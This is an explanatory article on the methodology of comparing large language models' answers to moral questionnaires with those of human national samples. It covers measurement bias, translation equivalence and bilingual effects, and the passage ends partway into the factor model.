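# Comparing language models with human populations on moral surveys: whether the surveys measure the same thing across languages and contexts

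## What a comparison between a model and a human population assumes

Psychologists measure people's moral views with questionnaires and use the scores to compare countries. Since the early 2020s, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often in several languages. They have then reported which human population each model's answers resemble.

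In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave a moral questionnaire and a set of survey questions to ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones, in English and in Chinese. They compared the moral questionnaire answers with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American people, and the survey answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American people. As is typical, both the Chinese and the American models answered more like the American people than the Chinese people on both sets of questions. Prompting in Chinese, or telling the model that it was from China, narrowed the gap only a little.

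A result like this compares the model's distances from two populations. It assumes that the two populations' scores are comparable with each other and that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the model as it does in people. Either assumption can fail while the other holds.

### The instruments

An instrument is a fixed set of questions or statements, called items, with a scoring rule. Most work on models uses a few instruments that psychologists and survey researchers built for people.

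Graham and colleagues published the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) in 2011. It is based on moral foundations theory, which proposes that people everywhere judge right and wrong by a few separate concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The questionnaire has 30 items, six per concern, in two parts. In the first part, respondents rate how relevant considerations such as the unequal treatment of some people are to their moral judgments. In the second, they rate how much they agree with statements such as "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Both parts use a scale from 0 to 5, as described in *MoralBench* (2024), a benchmark built partly on the MFQ.

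Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), introduced a successor, the MFQ-2. It has six foundations because it splits fairness into equality, a concern for equal treatment and outcomes, and proportionality, a concern that people get what their contribution deserves. They developed its 36 new items with data from 25 populations answering in their local languages. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. One loyalty item is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country".

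The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is much shorter. It has nine statements, each rated from 1 to 7. *The Greatest Good Benchmark* (2025), which adapts the scale for models, describes its two subscales. Five statements cover impartial beneficence, the view that one should promote everyone's welfare equally, even when this requires personal sacrifice. Four cover instrumental harm, the willingness to hurt someone for a greater good. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) reproduces one of the statements, which is about whether a person must give up a leg if that is the only way to save a stranger's life.

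The World Values Survey (WVS) is a long-running international opinion survey. In 19 items of its seventh wave, respondents rate how justifiable an action is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always). The actions include fare-dodging, bribe-taking, divorce, homosexuality, euthanasia and the death penalty.

Sacrificial dilemmas are short stories in which harming one person would save several; the runaway trolley is the best known. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) gives models versions that vary in whether the harm is direct and physical or remote, and in whether the respondent would have to act or only let something happen. The Moral Machine began as an online experiment in which visitors from many countries chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. A later project, MultiTP, extends the experiment's protocol to 107 languages and scores 19 models against each country's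 preferences. *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) summarizes the agreement as weak for most of the models.

### How a model comes to have a score

A model gets the questionnaire as text, usually one item at a time. Haslett and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell the model to respond only with a number from 1 to 5. The system prompt sometimes also gave the model a persona ("You are from China"). The next message listed the five answer options and one statement. Because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time, they repeated each item 20 times in each condition and took the mean.

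Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models in eight languages, with 100 repeats. She used the official translations of the items but machine translations of the instructions, which native speakers then checked. She told the models not to apologize, add disclaimers or use certain words, including "cannot", "unable" and "however". She averaged the item ratings for each foundation, as researchers do with people.

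Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, put fewer constraints on the models' answers. They asked ten models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, 20 times each, with no rules against hedging, then mapped the replies to the answer scale and kept the most frequent answer. This made refusals visible, ranging from 0.8 percent of replies for one Mistral model to 20.8 percent for Claude Opus 4.7. They had to drop eight questions from the comparison across models, most of them on controversial topics or particular institutions. Haslett and colleagues excluded five of their twenty models from the main WVS analysis because each refused some item, such as the one on abortion, in all 20 attempts. More of the models answered when the prompt included a persona. The items that models refuse are probably often those on which countries disagree most, so the missing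 items are unlikely to be a random subset of the survey.

Some researchers don't use written answers from the model. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) compares the probability that a model assigns to a statement calling an act justifiable with the probability of the opposite statement. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* tested Delphi, a system that judges short descriptions of conduct, by turning each Oxford statement into a pair of scenarios. In one pair, for example, someone either gives up a leg or keeps it. The human respondents did not answer in either of these ways.

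The studies above treat the model as one more respondent, whereas *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models' knowledge of populations, with a right answer for each country. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues asked GPT models to estimate the moral values of the average person in each of 48 countries, and compared the estimates with a survey of 93,198 people. The models overestimated care and underestimated purity.

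### Three ways in which scores stop being comparable

A rating of 4 on a purity item matters only as evidence of the respondent's concern for purity. This concern is a construct, which is the term for what an instrument is meant to measure. Psychologists assume that each respondent has some amount of this concern, which nobody can observe directly and which causes the answers to the purity items. They call that amount a latent trait. To estimate it, they usually add up or average a respondent's answers to the items of one scale, which gives a composite score. Most studies compare a model with a human baseline, which is the mean composite score of a national sample.

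Inferring a trait from a composite score can go wrong in different ways for different groups. Cross-cultural psychologists call this bias, and they call its absence equivalence. *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Research* (He and van de Vijver, 2012) stresses that bias is systematic, so it would recur if someone repeated the study. Asking a model 100 times instead of 20, or surveying ten times as many people, reduces the random error but not the bias. The paper classifies bias by whether it comes from the construct, the method or the item.

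Construct bias means that the concept being measured differs between the groups. One moral example is filial piety, the virtue of being a good son or daughter. In most cultures it covers respect, care and love for one's parents. The Chinese concept also includes obedience and an unlimited responsibility, which can include looking after needy parents in old age. A questionnaire on the narrower Western concept leaves out part of what Chinese respondents mean by filial piety, while one on the broader concept asks Western respondents about duties they hardly associate with it. Researchers can still compare the part that both groups recognise, if they state that the measure is incomplete for one of them.

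Method bias comes from the sample, the answer format or the way questions are asked, and it tends to shift all of a group's scores together. In *Bias and Equivalence in Cross-Cultural Assessment*, Van de Vijver and Tanzer (1997) imagine interviewers asking young people in France and the Netherlands, face to face, what they think of soft drugs. Because French drug law is stricter, French respondents may express more disapproval to an interviewer than they feel. An anonymous questionnaire might therefore show a different gap between the two countries.

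Item bias affects one question. An item is biased if people from different groups who have the same amount of the trait have different expected answers to it. For example, the MFQ-2 has an item on teaching children to be loyal to their country. If one country had compulsory patriotic lessons and another had a recent memory of dictatorship, a person from each might rate this item differently even if they were equally devoted to family, friends and colleagues. The word "country" would evoke their attitudes to the state, which the other loyalty items would not. This example is hypothetical, and data would be needed to show whether the item is biased in this way. A poor translation can also bias an item.

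Whether a test is biased also depends on which groups it is used to compare. Van de Vijver and Tanzer point out that a test may be biased between Germans and Japanese but unbiased between Germans and Danes. Evidence that the MFQ-2 performs well across human populations therefore applies only to comparisons among those populations. A model is another group, so the questionnaire may still be biased when it is used to compare people with a model.

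### How bias moves a model from one country to another

Van de Vijver and Tanzer illustrate the simplest case with thermometers. The Celsius and Kelvin scales have the same unit, but their zero points differ by 273 degrees, so readings from the two can be compared only after correcting for this offset. Researchers rarely know the offset for questionnaires.

The same idea gives a formula for the distance between a model and a population. Let h(g) be the true mean of population g, which is the mean that its composite scores would have if the trait alone determined them, and let b(g) be the measurement bias there. Leaving sampling error aside, the observed human mean is

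H(g) = h(g) + b(g).

Let m be the model's true mean and c(g) its measurement bias when it answers the version of the questionnaire made for population g. The model's observed mean on that version is

M(g) = m + c(g).

Subtracting one from the other gives the observed distance:

D(g) = |M(g) − H(g)| = |(m − h(g)) + (c(g) − b(g))|.

The first bracket is the real difference between the model and the population, and the second is the difference between their biases. The observed scores alone are not enough to separate the two.

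Survey bias that differs between countries can change which country a model appears to resemble. In an invented example, the true means on a scale from 1 to 5 are 3.6 for country A, 3.9 for country B and 3.7 for the model, so the model is nearer to A. If the questionnaire overstates A's mean by 0.3, understates B's by 0.15 and measures the model's correctly, the measured means are 3.9 for A and 3.75 for B, and the model appears nearer to B.

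| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| True human mean | 3.60 | 3.90 |
| Measurement bias | +0.30 | −0.15 |
| Observed human mean | 3.90 | 3.75 |
| True distance from the model (3.70) | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Observed distance, model free of bias | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Observed distance, model with each country's bias | 0.10 | 0.20 |

By the observed distances, B is by far the nearest country to the model. A now scores above B, which reverses their true order, so anyone who trusts the human baseline will also be wrong about which country scores higher.

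The best defence of current practice is the case in the last row of the table, where the researcher prompts the model in each country's language and the model picks up exactly the bias that the questionnaire has there. The model then scores 4.0 on A's version and 3.55 on B's, the second bracket of the formula becomes zero, and the comparison gives the true distances. This may happen with translation bias, because a model learns a language from text that its speakers wrote, and a translated word that sounds harsher than the original may sound harsher in that text too. It is less likely with other kinds of bias. A French teenager's caution in front of an interviewer comes from a situation that the model is not in, and if a survey agency interviewed mostly graduates, prompting in the right language will not make the model answer like a sample of graduates.

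The comparison can also be wrong if the model shares only part of each country's bias. If the model in the example shares less than a third of it, B still wrongly appears nearer than A. Above a third, the ranking is correct but the distances are still wrong. At two thirds, the model appears to match A perfectly, though its true distance from A is 0.1. The comparison therefore also depends on an assumption about whether, and how much, the model shares human biases, and this assumption needs its own test.

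The evidence so far does not justify taking this assumption for granted. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises earlier studies that found marked biases in models. On a personality questionnaire, three models agreed both with statements and with their opposites, an effect of up to 1.5 scale points, and translating an item changed models' scores by 5 to 20 percent. These figures come from personality and other standard scales, not from the moral instruments, and they do not show whether people who read the same translations shift by the same amount. Still, a bias of 1.5 points is five times the larger bias in the example.

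Many designs do not give the model a chance to share each population's bias. Wightman and colleagues prompted their models only in English and compared them with people in 30 countries, with only one model bias for thirty human ones. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) matches the language to the country on 101 WVS questions, but it uses English for Great Britain, Kenya and the United States, and Arabic for Egypt, Jordan and Morocco. Any bias peculiar to Kenya could enter the model's answers only through the part of the prompt that names the country.

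The formula also assumes that the model has a single true mean, which may not hold when it is prompted in several languages. In *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, GPT-4o-mini averaged 4.64 on care in English, French, Spanish and Russian, and 4.27 in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) likewise obtained different MFQ profiles from the same models in six languages, and cautiously describes them as apparent profiles. The gap of 0.37 in Aksoy's data could mean that the model expresses less concern for care in the second set of languages, or that the care items read differently in those languages, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which.

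Perfectly comparable human scores would not be enough either. If both biases were removed from the example, the observed human means would be the true ones. But if the model's scores were 0.1 too high in every language, it would score 3.8, which is 0.2 from A and 0.1 from B, so B would again appear to be the nearest country.

To guard against shifts of this sort, Haslett and colleagues standardised the ratings within each respondent and each model, subtracting the respondent's own mean over all items and dividing by the respondent's own spread. Someone who rates everything half a point too high then looks the same as someone who does not. The correction also hides real differences in how much people care about everything overall, and it cannot remove a bias in particular items. The models and the Americans rated the care items higher than those of any other foundation, while the Chinese respondents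 gave them only average ratings. When Haslett and colleagues dropped the six care items, the Americans' advantage in similarity to the models fell by about a third. Chinese respondents may rank care lower, or the Chinese wording of those items may draw lower ratings from people who care just as much. Standardising within respondents cannot distinguish between these explanations. Most of the advantage remained without the care items, though, so a bias confined to them would not account for the whole result.

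### What each kind of claim needs

Studies of models draw several different conclusions from the same scores, and some require much weaker assumptions than others. Psychometricians state these assumptions formally as levels of measurement invariance. The following is a summary in plain language.

| Claim | Example | What has to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to one item | The model and most people in A choose "never justifiable" for bribery | The item has the same meaning and the same answer options in both versions. If the claim is about a shared attitude, the item must also be free of bias between A and the model. |
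| Same ordering of concerns | Both put care above loyalty, and loyalty above purity | Each scale measures the same concern in both, and no scale has a bias of its own large enough to close the gap to the next. A shift common to all scales does no harm. |
| Same correlations | Where care is high, fairness is high, in both | Each scale measures the same concern, and its items follow that concern equally closely, in both. Any bias is the same for every respondent in a group. |
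| Same mean | The model's loyalty score equals A's | Each point on the scale stands for the same amount of the concern in both, and the model's bias equals A's. |
| Nearest population | The model is closer to A than to B | The conditions for "same mean" hold for every population on the list, or the mismatches are too small to change the order. |

The claim about one item involves no scale and no averaging, so it is safe as a report of which option was chosen. But it is hard to check as a report of a moral attitude, because researchers usually find item bias by comparing people from different groups who have the same total score, and a single item has no total score.

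Whether a bias changes the order of the foundation scores depends on the gaps between them. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) uses a reference sample of 1,282 Norwegians who scored five to seven points lower on loyalty, authority and purity than on care and fairness. With six items per scale, that gap is roughly one point per item, so a bias of 0.3 points per item would not reverse it. A bias could more easily change the order among loyalty, authority and purity, whose scores are closer together.

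Correlations are unaffected by constant bias, because adding the same amount to everyone's score does not change them. In the Norwegian sample, care and fairness correlate at 0.61, the other three foundations correlate with one another at 0.64 to 0.67, and correlations between the two groups are much weaker. But to test whether a model has the same pattern, a researcher also needs many model respondents. Twenty runs of one model are more like one person answering twenty times than like twenty people. Researchers usually use different personas or different models instead, and each choice requires its own assumption about what can stand in for a person.

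The claim that the model's mean equals A's assumes that the model and A have the same bias. It concerns only one human population, so A's scores need not be comparable with B's. Aksoy found no significant difference between GPT-4o-mini and her human respondents on loyalty. That result could come from equal concern for loyalty, or from unequal concern offset by different biases.

Most headlines are about which population a model is nearest to, and that claim requires the strongest assumptions. The assumptions must be stricter still when more countries are compared, because the countries' means crowd together on a scale only a few points long. If 25 national means were evenly spread across one scale point, neighbours would be about 0.04 apart. In *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), where models answered the MFQ-2 under country personas, the larger of two Mistral models was 0.341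 from the Moroccan sample and 0.346 from the Egyptian one. A bias of one hundredth of a point in either country could reverse that order.

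## Getting the questions to mean the same in each language

Translation can easily shift a country's mean by more than a hundredth of a point. Sometimes the cause is a translator's poor choice, which a second translator can correct. A key word with no real counterpart in the other language is harder to deal with, because even if every competent translator chooses the same word, it will still mean something different. The best-studied example is "immoral".

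### Whether the concept carries over

In *Immorality East and West* (2015), Buchtel, Guan and colleagues wanted to find out which acts Chinese and Western people call immoral, without defining the word beforehand. They first checked that *bu daode* was the right Chinese translation, and by ordinary standards it is. Dictionaries and official documents supported it. Of 16 bilingual students in Hong Kong who translated "immoral", 15 wrote *bu daode*. Another 31 chose between *bu daode* and a word closer to "evil", and all picked *bu daode*.

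In the first study, 609 students in Canada, Australia, Hong Kong, Shanghai and Beijing completed the sentence "That person is really immoral. For example, he/she…". Killing was among the ten most common answers in Canada and in Australia, but Chinese students almost never mentioned it. Spitting in the street was a common answer among Chinese students, but Canadian and Australian students rarely gave it.

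The Chinese students may not have thought of anything as extreme as murder, so the second study showed 480 students the same 26 acts. For each act they chose between "immoral", "wrong, but immoral isn't the best word" and "not wrong at all". In Beijing, 70 percent called spitting in the street immoral, against 11 percent of Westerners. Only 42 percent in Beijing called killing a person immoral, against 81 percent of Westerners. The other 58 percent in Beijing all said that killing was wrong but that *bu daode* wasn't the best word for it.

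In the third study, 128 Americans and 315 mainland Chinese sorted the same acts and rated how harmful and how uncivilised each was. Among Americans, the share who called an act immoral correlated at 0.92 with its average harmfulness and at 0.75 with its incivility. Among the Chinese, it correlated at 0.27 with harmfulness and 0.83 with incivility. Yet the two groups largely agreed about which acts were harmful, with a correlation of 0.80. On a questionnaire, they would therefore rank these acts in much the same order by harmfulness, but not by immorality.

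Dranseika, Berniūnas and Silius (2018), in *Immorality and Bu Daode, Unculturedness and Bu Wenming*, looked at how far each language separates immorality from bad manners. They asked 349 people in the United States, China and Lithuania to list either immoral acts or uncultured ones. Of the ten most common acts, seven appeared on both lists in Chinese, three in Lithuanian, and only one, stealing, in English. Berniūnas (2019), in *Mongolian yos surtakhuun and WEIRD "morality"*, then gave the task to 95 people in Mongolia, most of them students. The Mongolian term for morality, *yos surtakhuun*, was coined at the start of the Soviet era to translate the European notion. It was built from *yos*, an older word for custom and the proper way of doing things.

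| Word for "immoral" | People listing | Most common answers | Who named killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| English: *immoral* | 60 | killing 82%, stealing 78%, cheating 42% | 82% |
| Lithuanian: *amoralu* | 61 | lying 46%, stealing 43%, killing 38% | 38% |
| Chinese: *bu daode* | 57 | being loud in public 49%, littering 47%, spitting 42% | one person |
| Mongolian: *yos surtakhuungui* | 49 | disrespect 33%, lying 16%, disturbing or burdening others 16% | two people |

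The samples were not well matched. The Americans were paid online workers with a median age of 30, while the Chinese and Lithuanians came mostly from universities and had a median age of 22. The Mongolians did the task at the end of a longer questionnaire and listed only about three acts each. But the researchers recruited the Lithuanians in the same way as the Chinese, and the Lithuanians still put killing in their top three, so student samples alone don't explain why killing was absent from the Chinese lists.

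Dranseika and colleagues tested two other Chinese words to see whether either was a better match for "immoral". *Bu lunli*, roughly "unethical", brought to mind insults, fighting, adultery and neglect of one's duties to parents, and only two of its top ten acts were also on the American list for "immoral". *Bu hefa*, "unlawful", was the closest match, with four acts in common: killing, stealing, cheating and rape. But translators couldn't use it for "immoral", because many immoral acts are legal.

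Chinese and American people are much closer in their attitudes to serious harm, such as killing, than their use of the word "immoral" suggests. Psychologists can ask about morality without using the word, by describing an act and asking whether it would still be wrong if the authorities allowed it, and whether it would be wrong in other places too. People who answer yes to both treat the rule as a moral one, and those who answer no treat it as a convention, like driving on the left. The same three researchers put these questions to Chinese, American and Lithuanian participants in *Moralization East and West*. The Chinese were slightly more inclined than the others to treat typical moral offences as moral in this sense, and they were the only group who also strongly moralised uncultured behaviour. *Are there different moral domains?* (Berniūnas, Dranseika and Sousa, 2016) found that participants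 in Mongolia moralised offences in all five of the areas that moral foundations theory distinguishes.

How much this matters depends on the instrument. The World Values Survey asks whether acts are "justifiable" rather than "moral", though the translation of "justifiable" also needs checking. Several statements in the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale say that something is "morally wrong" or "morally necessary", and a Chinese version will probably need *daode* in each. The purity item about "disgusting" things in the older Moral Foundations Questionnaire has a similar weakness. *Mapping the everyday concept of disgust in five cultures* compared the features people associate with "disgust" in English and with its usual equivalents in Spanish, German, Arabic and Chinese, and the results cast doubt on whether the five words name the same concept.

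This difference in word use affects models too. If a model rates killing as less *bu daode* in Chinese than "immoral" in English, it may simply be using the Chinese word as people in Beijing do. In that case, it would be a mistake to read the lower rating as a more permissive attitude to killing, just as it would be for the Beijing students.

### Four ways to check a translation

Back-translation is the most familiar check. One translator translates the questionnaire into the new language, and a second, who has not seen the original, translates it back. The researcher compares the back-translation with the original, and the translators revise any item whose meaning differs between the two. This catches omissions, misreadings and missing negatives, and it lets a researcher who can't read the new language help with the check.

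The main weakness of back-translation is that the researcher never examines the text respondents will read. A good back-translator can guess what a clumsy sentence was supposed to mean and write a natural English one, which hides the clumsiness. Back-translation also favors literal wording, since a word-for-word translation is the easiest to reverse. And it can't detect a difference in meaning if both translators follow the same dictionary convention. For example, if the first translates "immoral" as *bu daode*, the second will translate *bu daode* back as "immoral".

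Team translation puts the discussion in the target language. The version known as TRAPD, which survey methodologists developed and the European Social Survey uses, takes its name from its five steps:

1. **Translation.** At least two translators each produce a draft independently.
2. **Review.** The translators go through the drafts together with a reviewer who knows questionnaire design, and choose or combine wordings.
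3. **Adjudication.** Someone with authority over the final text settles the remaining disagreements.
4. **Pretesting.** Members of the target population try the questionnaire.
5. **Documentation.** The team records each problem and the reasons for its decision.

In the review step, people who know the language compare alternative wordings, so they can catch a word that is accurate but too formal, too strong or regionally odd. They miss blind spots that the whole team shares. Translators tend to be educated bilinguals, and their sense of a word may differ from that of a respondent who speaks one language. Such differences can be large. Students in Hong Kong answered the same written Chinese question as the mainland students in Buchtel and colleagues' first study, yet their lists of immoral acts correlated significantly with the Western lists. A team from Hong Kong could easily approve a wording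 that people in Beijing understand differently.

Survey researchers test that understanding directly with cognitive interviews. The interviewer asks someone to answer an item while thinking aloud, or follows up with questions such as "What did you take 'immoral' to mean here?" and "What examples came to mind?" For a comparison between countries, interviewers have to do this in every language, including the original, because English speakers may not understand the item as its author intended either. Interviews can reveal a misunderstanding that no translator predicted, but they usually involve a few dozen people at most, so they can't show how common the misunderstanding is or how much it changes the mean. People also tend to think harder about a question when they are asked to explain it.

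The International Test Commission, an association of psychological societies and test publishers, publishes guidelines for adapting tests. The second edition has 18 guidelines, which run from preconditions and development to statistical confirmation, administration, scoring and documentation. One precondition is that developers check whether the construct overlaps enough between the populations. For "immoral", this would have meant asking the questions above before translating anything. The guidelines also call for evidence that instructions and items have a similar meaning, pilot data, and statistical evidence of equivalence. They don't specify how much overlap is enough, and a team can follow all of them and still have a biased item.

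### One question taken through the steps

In *The immorality of too much money*, Trager and Atari (2025) asked 4,351 people in 20 countries, "Is it morally wrong to have too much money?" Respondents answered on a scale from 1 (not wrong at all) to 5 (extremely wrong). A professional service translated the whole survey, which included the MFQ-2, into Spanish, French, Arabic, Japanese and Russian. Independent bilingual researchers checked the translations, and the translators and researchers then resolved their disagreements together with Atari. China was not one of the 20 countries, but another team might want to add it.

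The first translator writes *You tai duo qian shi bu daode de ma?* The back-translator, working from that sentence alone, writes "Is it immoral to have too much money?" The only difference from the original is "immoral" in place of "morally wrong", which few researchers would count as a change, so the item passes.

The Chinese sentence may nonetheless mean something else. Given how people in mainland China use *bu daode*, a respondent there may consider whether great wealth is uncivilised, and think of showing off or of rich people behaving badly in public. An American is more likely to consider whether the wealth harms anyone. A Chinese and an American respondent who both think great wealth is harmless but vulgar could then give different answers.

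Translation can also change the strength of a question. In English, "too much" implies excess. *Tai duo* usually does as well, but in casual speech *tai* can also mean "so very". Someone who reads the phrase that way will be judging a large fortune rather than an excessive one, and will probably condemn it less. Back-translation would miss this difference, because "too much" is the standard English for *tai duo*.

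In a team translation, a second translator might write *zai daode shang shi cuo de*, "wrong in terms of morality", where the first wrote *bu daode*. The reviewer comparing the drafts then has a reason to ask how they differ, and one translator may remark that people say *bu daode* about queue-jumpers. The second wording moves the emphasis to "wrong", but it still contains *daode*, so some of the connotation may remain. If both translators had chosen the same word, the question might not have come up.

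The team could next interview a dozen people in Beijing and a dozen in Chicago, asking what kind of rich person they were picturing and what, if anything, was wrong with having the money. If people in Beijing talk about manners and people in Chicago talk about exploitation, the item needs revising, even if the average ratings are equal.

The team could drop the moral term in both languages and ask, "How wrong is it to have more money than one could ever need?" This removes *daode* and replaces "too much" with something easier to translate. Revising the original so that it translates well is called decentring. But people in the 20 countries answered the old question, so the team would have to ask the new one there or give up the comparison with the existing data. Alternatively, the team could keep the old item and add separate ratings of harm and incivility, which would at least show which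 of the two the Chinese answers follow.

### When to adapt a scenario

Dilemmas raise a different problem because an accurate translation can still make no sense to the reader. PsyPost's *Yali horticulturalists in Papua are less willing to sacrifice one person* describes a study that gave the trolley dilemma to 109 Yali people and 95 Canadians. In a faithful translation of the standard version, people who may never have seen a railway would have to imagine a runaway trolley, a track switch and workers who can't escape. Some of their reluctance to act could come from doubts about whether the switch would work.

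A researcher should adapt a scenario when respondents lack the knowledge to understand it, or when a detail has a different moral meaning locally. The trolley could become a falling tree that someone can push towards one person and away from five. Before changing anything, the researcher should write down what the dilemma is meant to test and keep that fixed: how many people die in each case, how certain the deaths are, whether the victim's death is the means of saving the others or a side effect, whether the respondent has to touch anyone, and whether the people are strangers. The last condition is hard to meet in a small community, where five people in the forest are almost certain to be somebody's relatives and a killing might start a feud.

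Adapting the story makes it easier to understand but adds a new difference between the groups. If Canadians read about the trolley and the Yali read about the tree, a gap between their answers could come from the people or from the stories. Giving both groups the tree story removes that difference, as long as Canadians find it as believable as the Yali do. The researcher could also give each version to half the Canadians. If 70 percent would act in the trolley story and 60 percent in the tree story, switching to the tree lowers the Canadian figure by ten points. Subtracting those ten points from the gap with the Yali assumes that the switch would affect the Yali in the same way, which researchers can't test if the Yali can't follow the trolley story.

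Studies of models adapt scenarios too. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) rewrote 1,048 scenarios from a Chinese multiple-choice benchmark as first-person stories. This put them in the same format as the study's 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and the stories ask for the same verdict. For the human baseline, they converted the benchmark's "right choice" labels into verdicts on the rewritten stories. The people who provided those labels never read the stories in that form, so some of the difference between the human baseline and a model's verdicts may come from the rewriting.

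### The same person in two languages

The same person may answer a question differently in another language, even if the translation is perfect. In 2014, Costa and colleagues gave bilinguals the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop a runaway trolley is to push a large man off a bridge to his death. One experiment included 725 native speakers of Spanish or English who had learned the other language. About 18 percent of those who read the dilemma in their native language would push the man, compared with about 44 percent of those who read it in the foreign language. When people only had to flip a switch, 81 percent would do it in the native language and 80 percent in the foreign one.

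Meta-analyses since then have generally found a much smaller average effect in the same direction. Researchers have also found the effect among people who learned their second language informally.

Poor comprehension cannot fully explain the 2014 figures. People who don't follow the story may answer more or less at random, which would pull any percentage towards 50. To raise the footbridge figure from 18 to 44 percent, about 81 percent of the foreign-language readers would have to answer at random. The same rate of guessing would have cut the figure for the switch from 81 to about 56 percent, but it stayed at 80.

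Most of the dispute is about whether a foreign language makes people think harder or feel less. Both would produce more sacrifices on the footbridge, so the basic dilemma can't tell them apart. In 2017, Hayakawa and colleagues used a method called process dissociation, which adds dilemmas where the harm would not even bring about a better outcome. Let U be the probability that a person follows the better outcome and D the probability that, when outcomes do not decide the matter, the person rejects the harm. Then

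P(reject harm, when it has no greater benefit) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject harm, when it has a greater benefit) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. If using a foreign language made people deliberate more about consequences, U should rise. Hayakawa and colleagues found that D fell and U did not rise, which fits a weaker aversion to doing harm better than it fits more careful reasoning.

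Something other than emotion could explain a weaker aversion. Geipel and colleagues proposed in 2015 that people learn social and moral norms mostly in their native language, so a foreign language brings those norms to mind less readily. This would also be compatible with a lower D. *Language Nativeness Modulates Physiological Responses to Moral vs. Immoral Concepts* supports some role for bodily reactions, which differed depending on whether Chinese–English bilinguals read moral and immoral words in their native language. The words were well matched across the two languages. On a scale from 1 to 9, students gave the immoral words an average of 2.11 in English and 1.88 in Chinese, and the moral words 7.14 and 7.28. Words with similar rated meanings can therefore still affect a bilingual reader differently. This leaves open whether the bodily reaction changes the moral choice.

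Whichever explanation is right, language is a poor stand-in for culture. More of the bilinguals in these experiments said they would push the man when they read the dilemma in their other language, although their culture had not changed. Respondents in Hong Kong and mainland China also gave different answers despite using the same language.

This affects human baselines. Trager and Atari had their survey translated into five languages, none of which is widely spoken in Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, so respondents there presumably answered in English, which many of them speak as a second or third language. People who use English daily at school and work may not show the effect that experimenters find in language learners, and most of the evidence is about dilemmas, not questionnaire ratings. A cautious researcher would still offer a choice of languages and record which one each person used.

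Models are only loosely analogous to bilinguals. They have no childhood language or bodily reactions, so neither explanation for weaker aversion obviously applies to them. But inferring culture from language is no safer for models than for bilinguals. GPT-4o-mini's lower care scores in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Farsi don't show that it had taken on the values of people who speak those languages.

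### What a similarity score can certify

Careful translation is slow, and researchers who test models in many languages often use machine translation. To check it they may compute how similar the two texts are. A language model turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v:

similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

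A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction, and texts about similar things tend to score higher.

Li and colleagues checked their translations more thoroughly than this in their study of whether a model's verdict depends on the language of a dilemma or the language the model reasons in. DeepSeek-R1 translated the Reddit posts into Chinese, and Qwen3-235B translated the Chinese scenarios into English. Embeddings from mBERT, a multilingual language model, gave average similarities of 0.71 and 0.79 between the originals and their translations. Two bilingual speakers checked a selection by hand. Li and colleagues also compared five language models' ratings of the moral content of each story in both languages.

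An average of 0.71 means little without other scores to compare it with, because unrelated texts often score well above zero and good human translations rarely reach 1. A researcher can find the useful range by scoring expert-approved translations, random pairs, and translations with deliberate faults, such as a missing "not" or "wrong" changed to "extremely wrong". If the faulty translations score about as high as the good ones, the score can't detect those faults.

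Comparing the embeddings of a text and its translation will probably miss many differences in meaning. One common method averages the embeddings of all the words in a text. Replacing one word in a 300-word story then moves the average by only about one three-hundredth of the difference between the two words, apart from any effect on the surrounding words. Yet that word may make the narrator sound cruel. One word affects the average more in a ten-word questionnaire item, but "immoral" and *bu daode* occur in similar contexts, such as discussions of ethics and education, so the pair is likely to score as similar.

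Similarity scores can also be too low. Li and colleagues replaced some idioms and names of online platforms with local equivalents. They judged that these kept the same meaning, even though their similarity scores were low to moderate. Rejecting every translation below some cut-off would remove these adaptations and keep more literal versions that Chinese readers might find strange. The score is most useful for finding large errors, such as a missing paragraph or the wrong story, and for choosing which items a bilingual person should read first.

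The ratings of moral content are a more relevant check. For each moral foundation, the ratings of the original and translated stories correlated at 0.83 or more, and their averages hardly differed. But a correlation of 0.83 leaves about 31 percent of the variance unshared, so individual stories may have changed considerably. Shifts in opposite directions would cancel out in the average. Both translating models were also among the five raters. If DeepSeek-R1 treats a Chinese word as equivalent to an English one when translating, it may well do the same when rating.

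Li and colleagues also repeated their main analysis with Google Translate and found a similar pattern, so the result is unlikely to have come from the quirks of one translator. This check is less useful for ruling out a problem with a word that all translators render the same way. In Hong Kong, for example, 46 of 47 bilingual people agreed on the translation *bu daode*.

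## Testing whether scores are comparable across human groups

The wording of a questionnaire doesn't show how much bias remains after careful translation, so psychometricians estimate the bias from people's answers. They infer each person's latent trait from the whole set of items and look for items whose answers differ from what the answers to the other items predict.

### The factor model

Most of these tests start from the factor model, which treats each answer as a straight-line function of the latent trait:

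answer = intercept + loading × latent trait + error

For person i in group g answering item p, the same equation in symbols is

y(ipg) = ν(pg) + λ(pg) η(ig) + ε(ipg)

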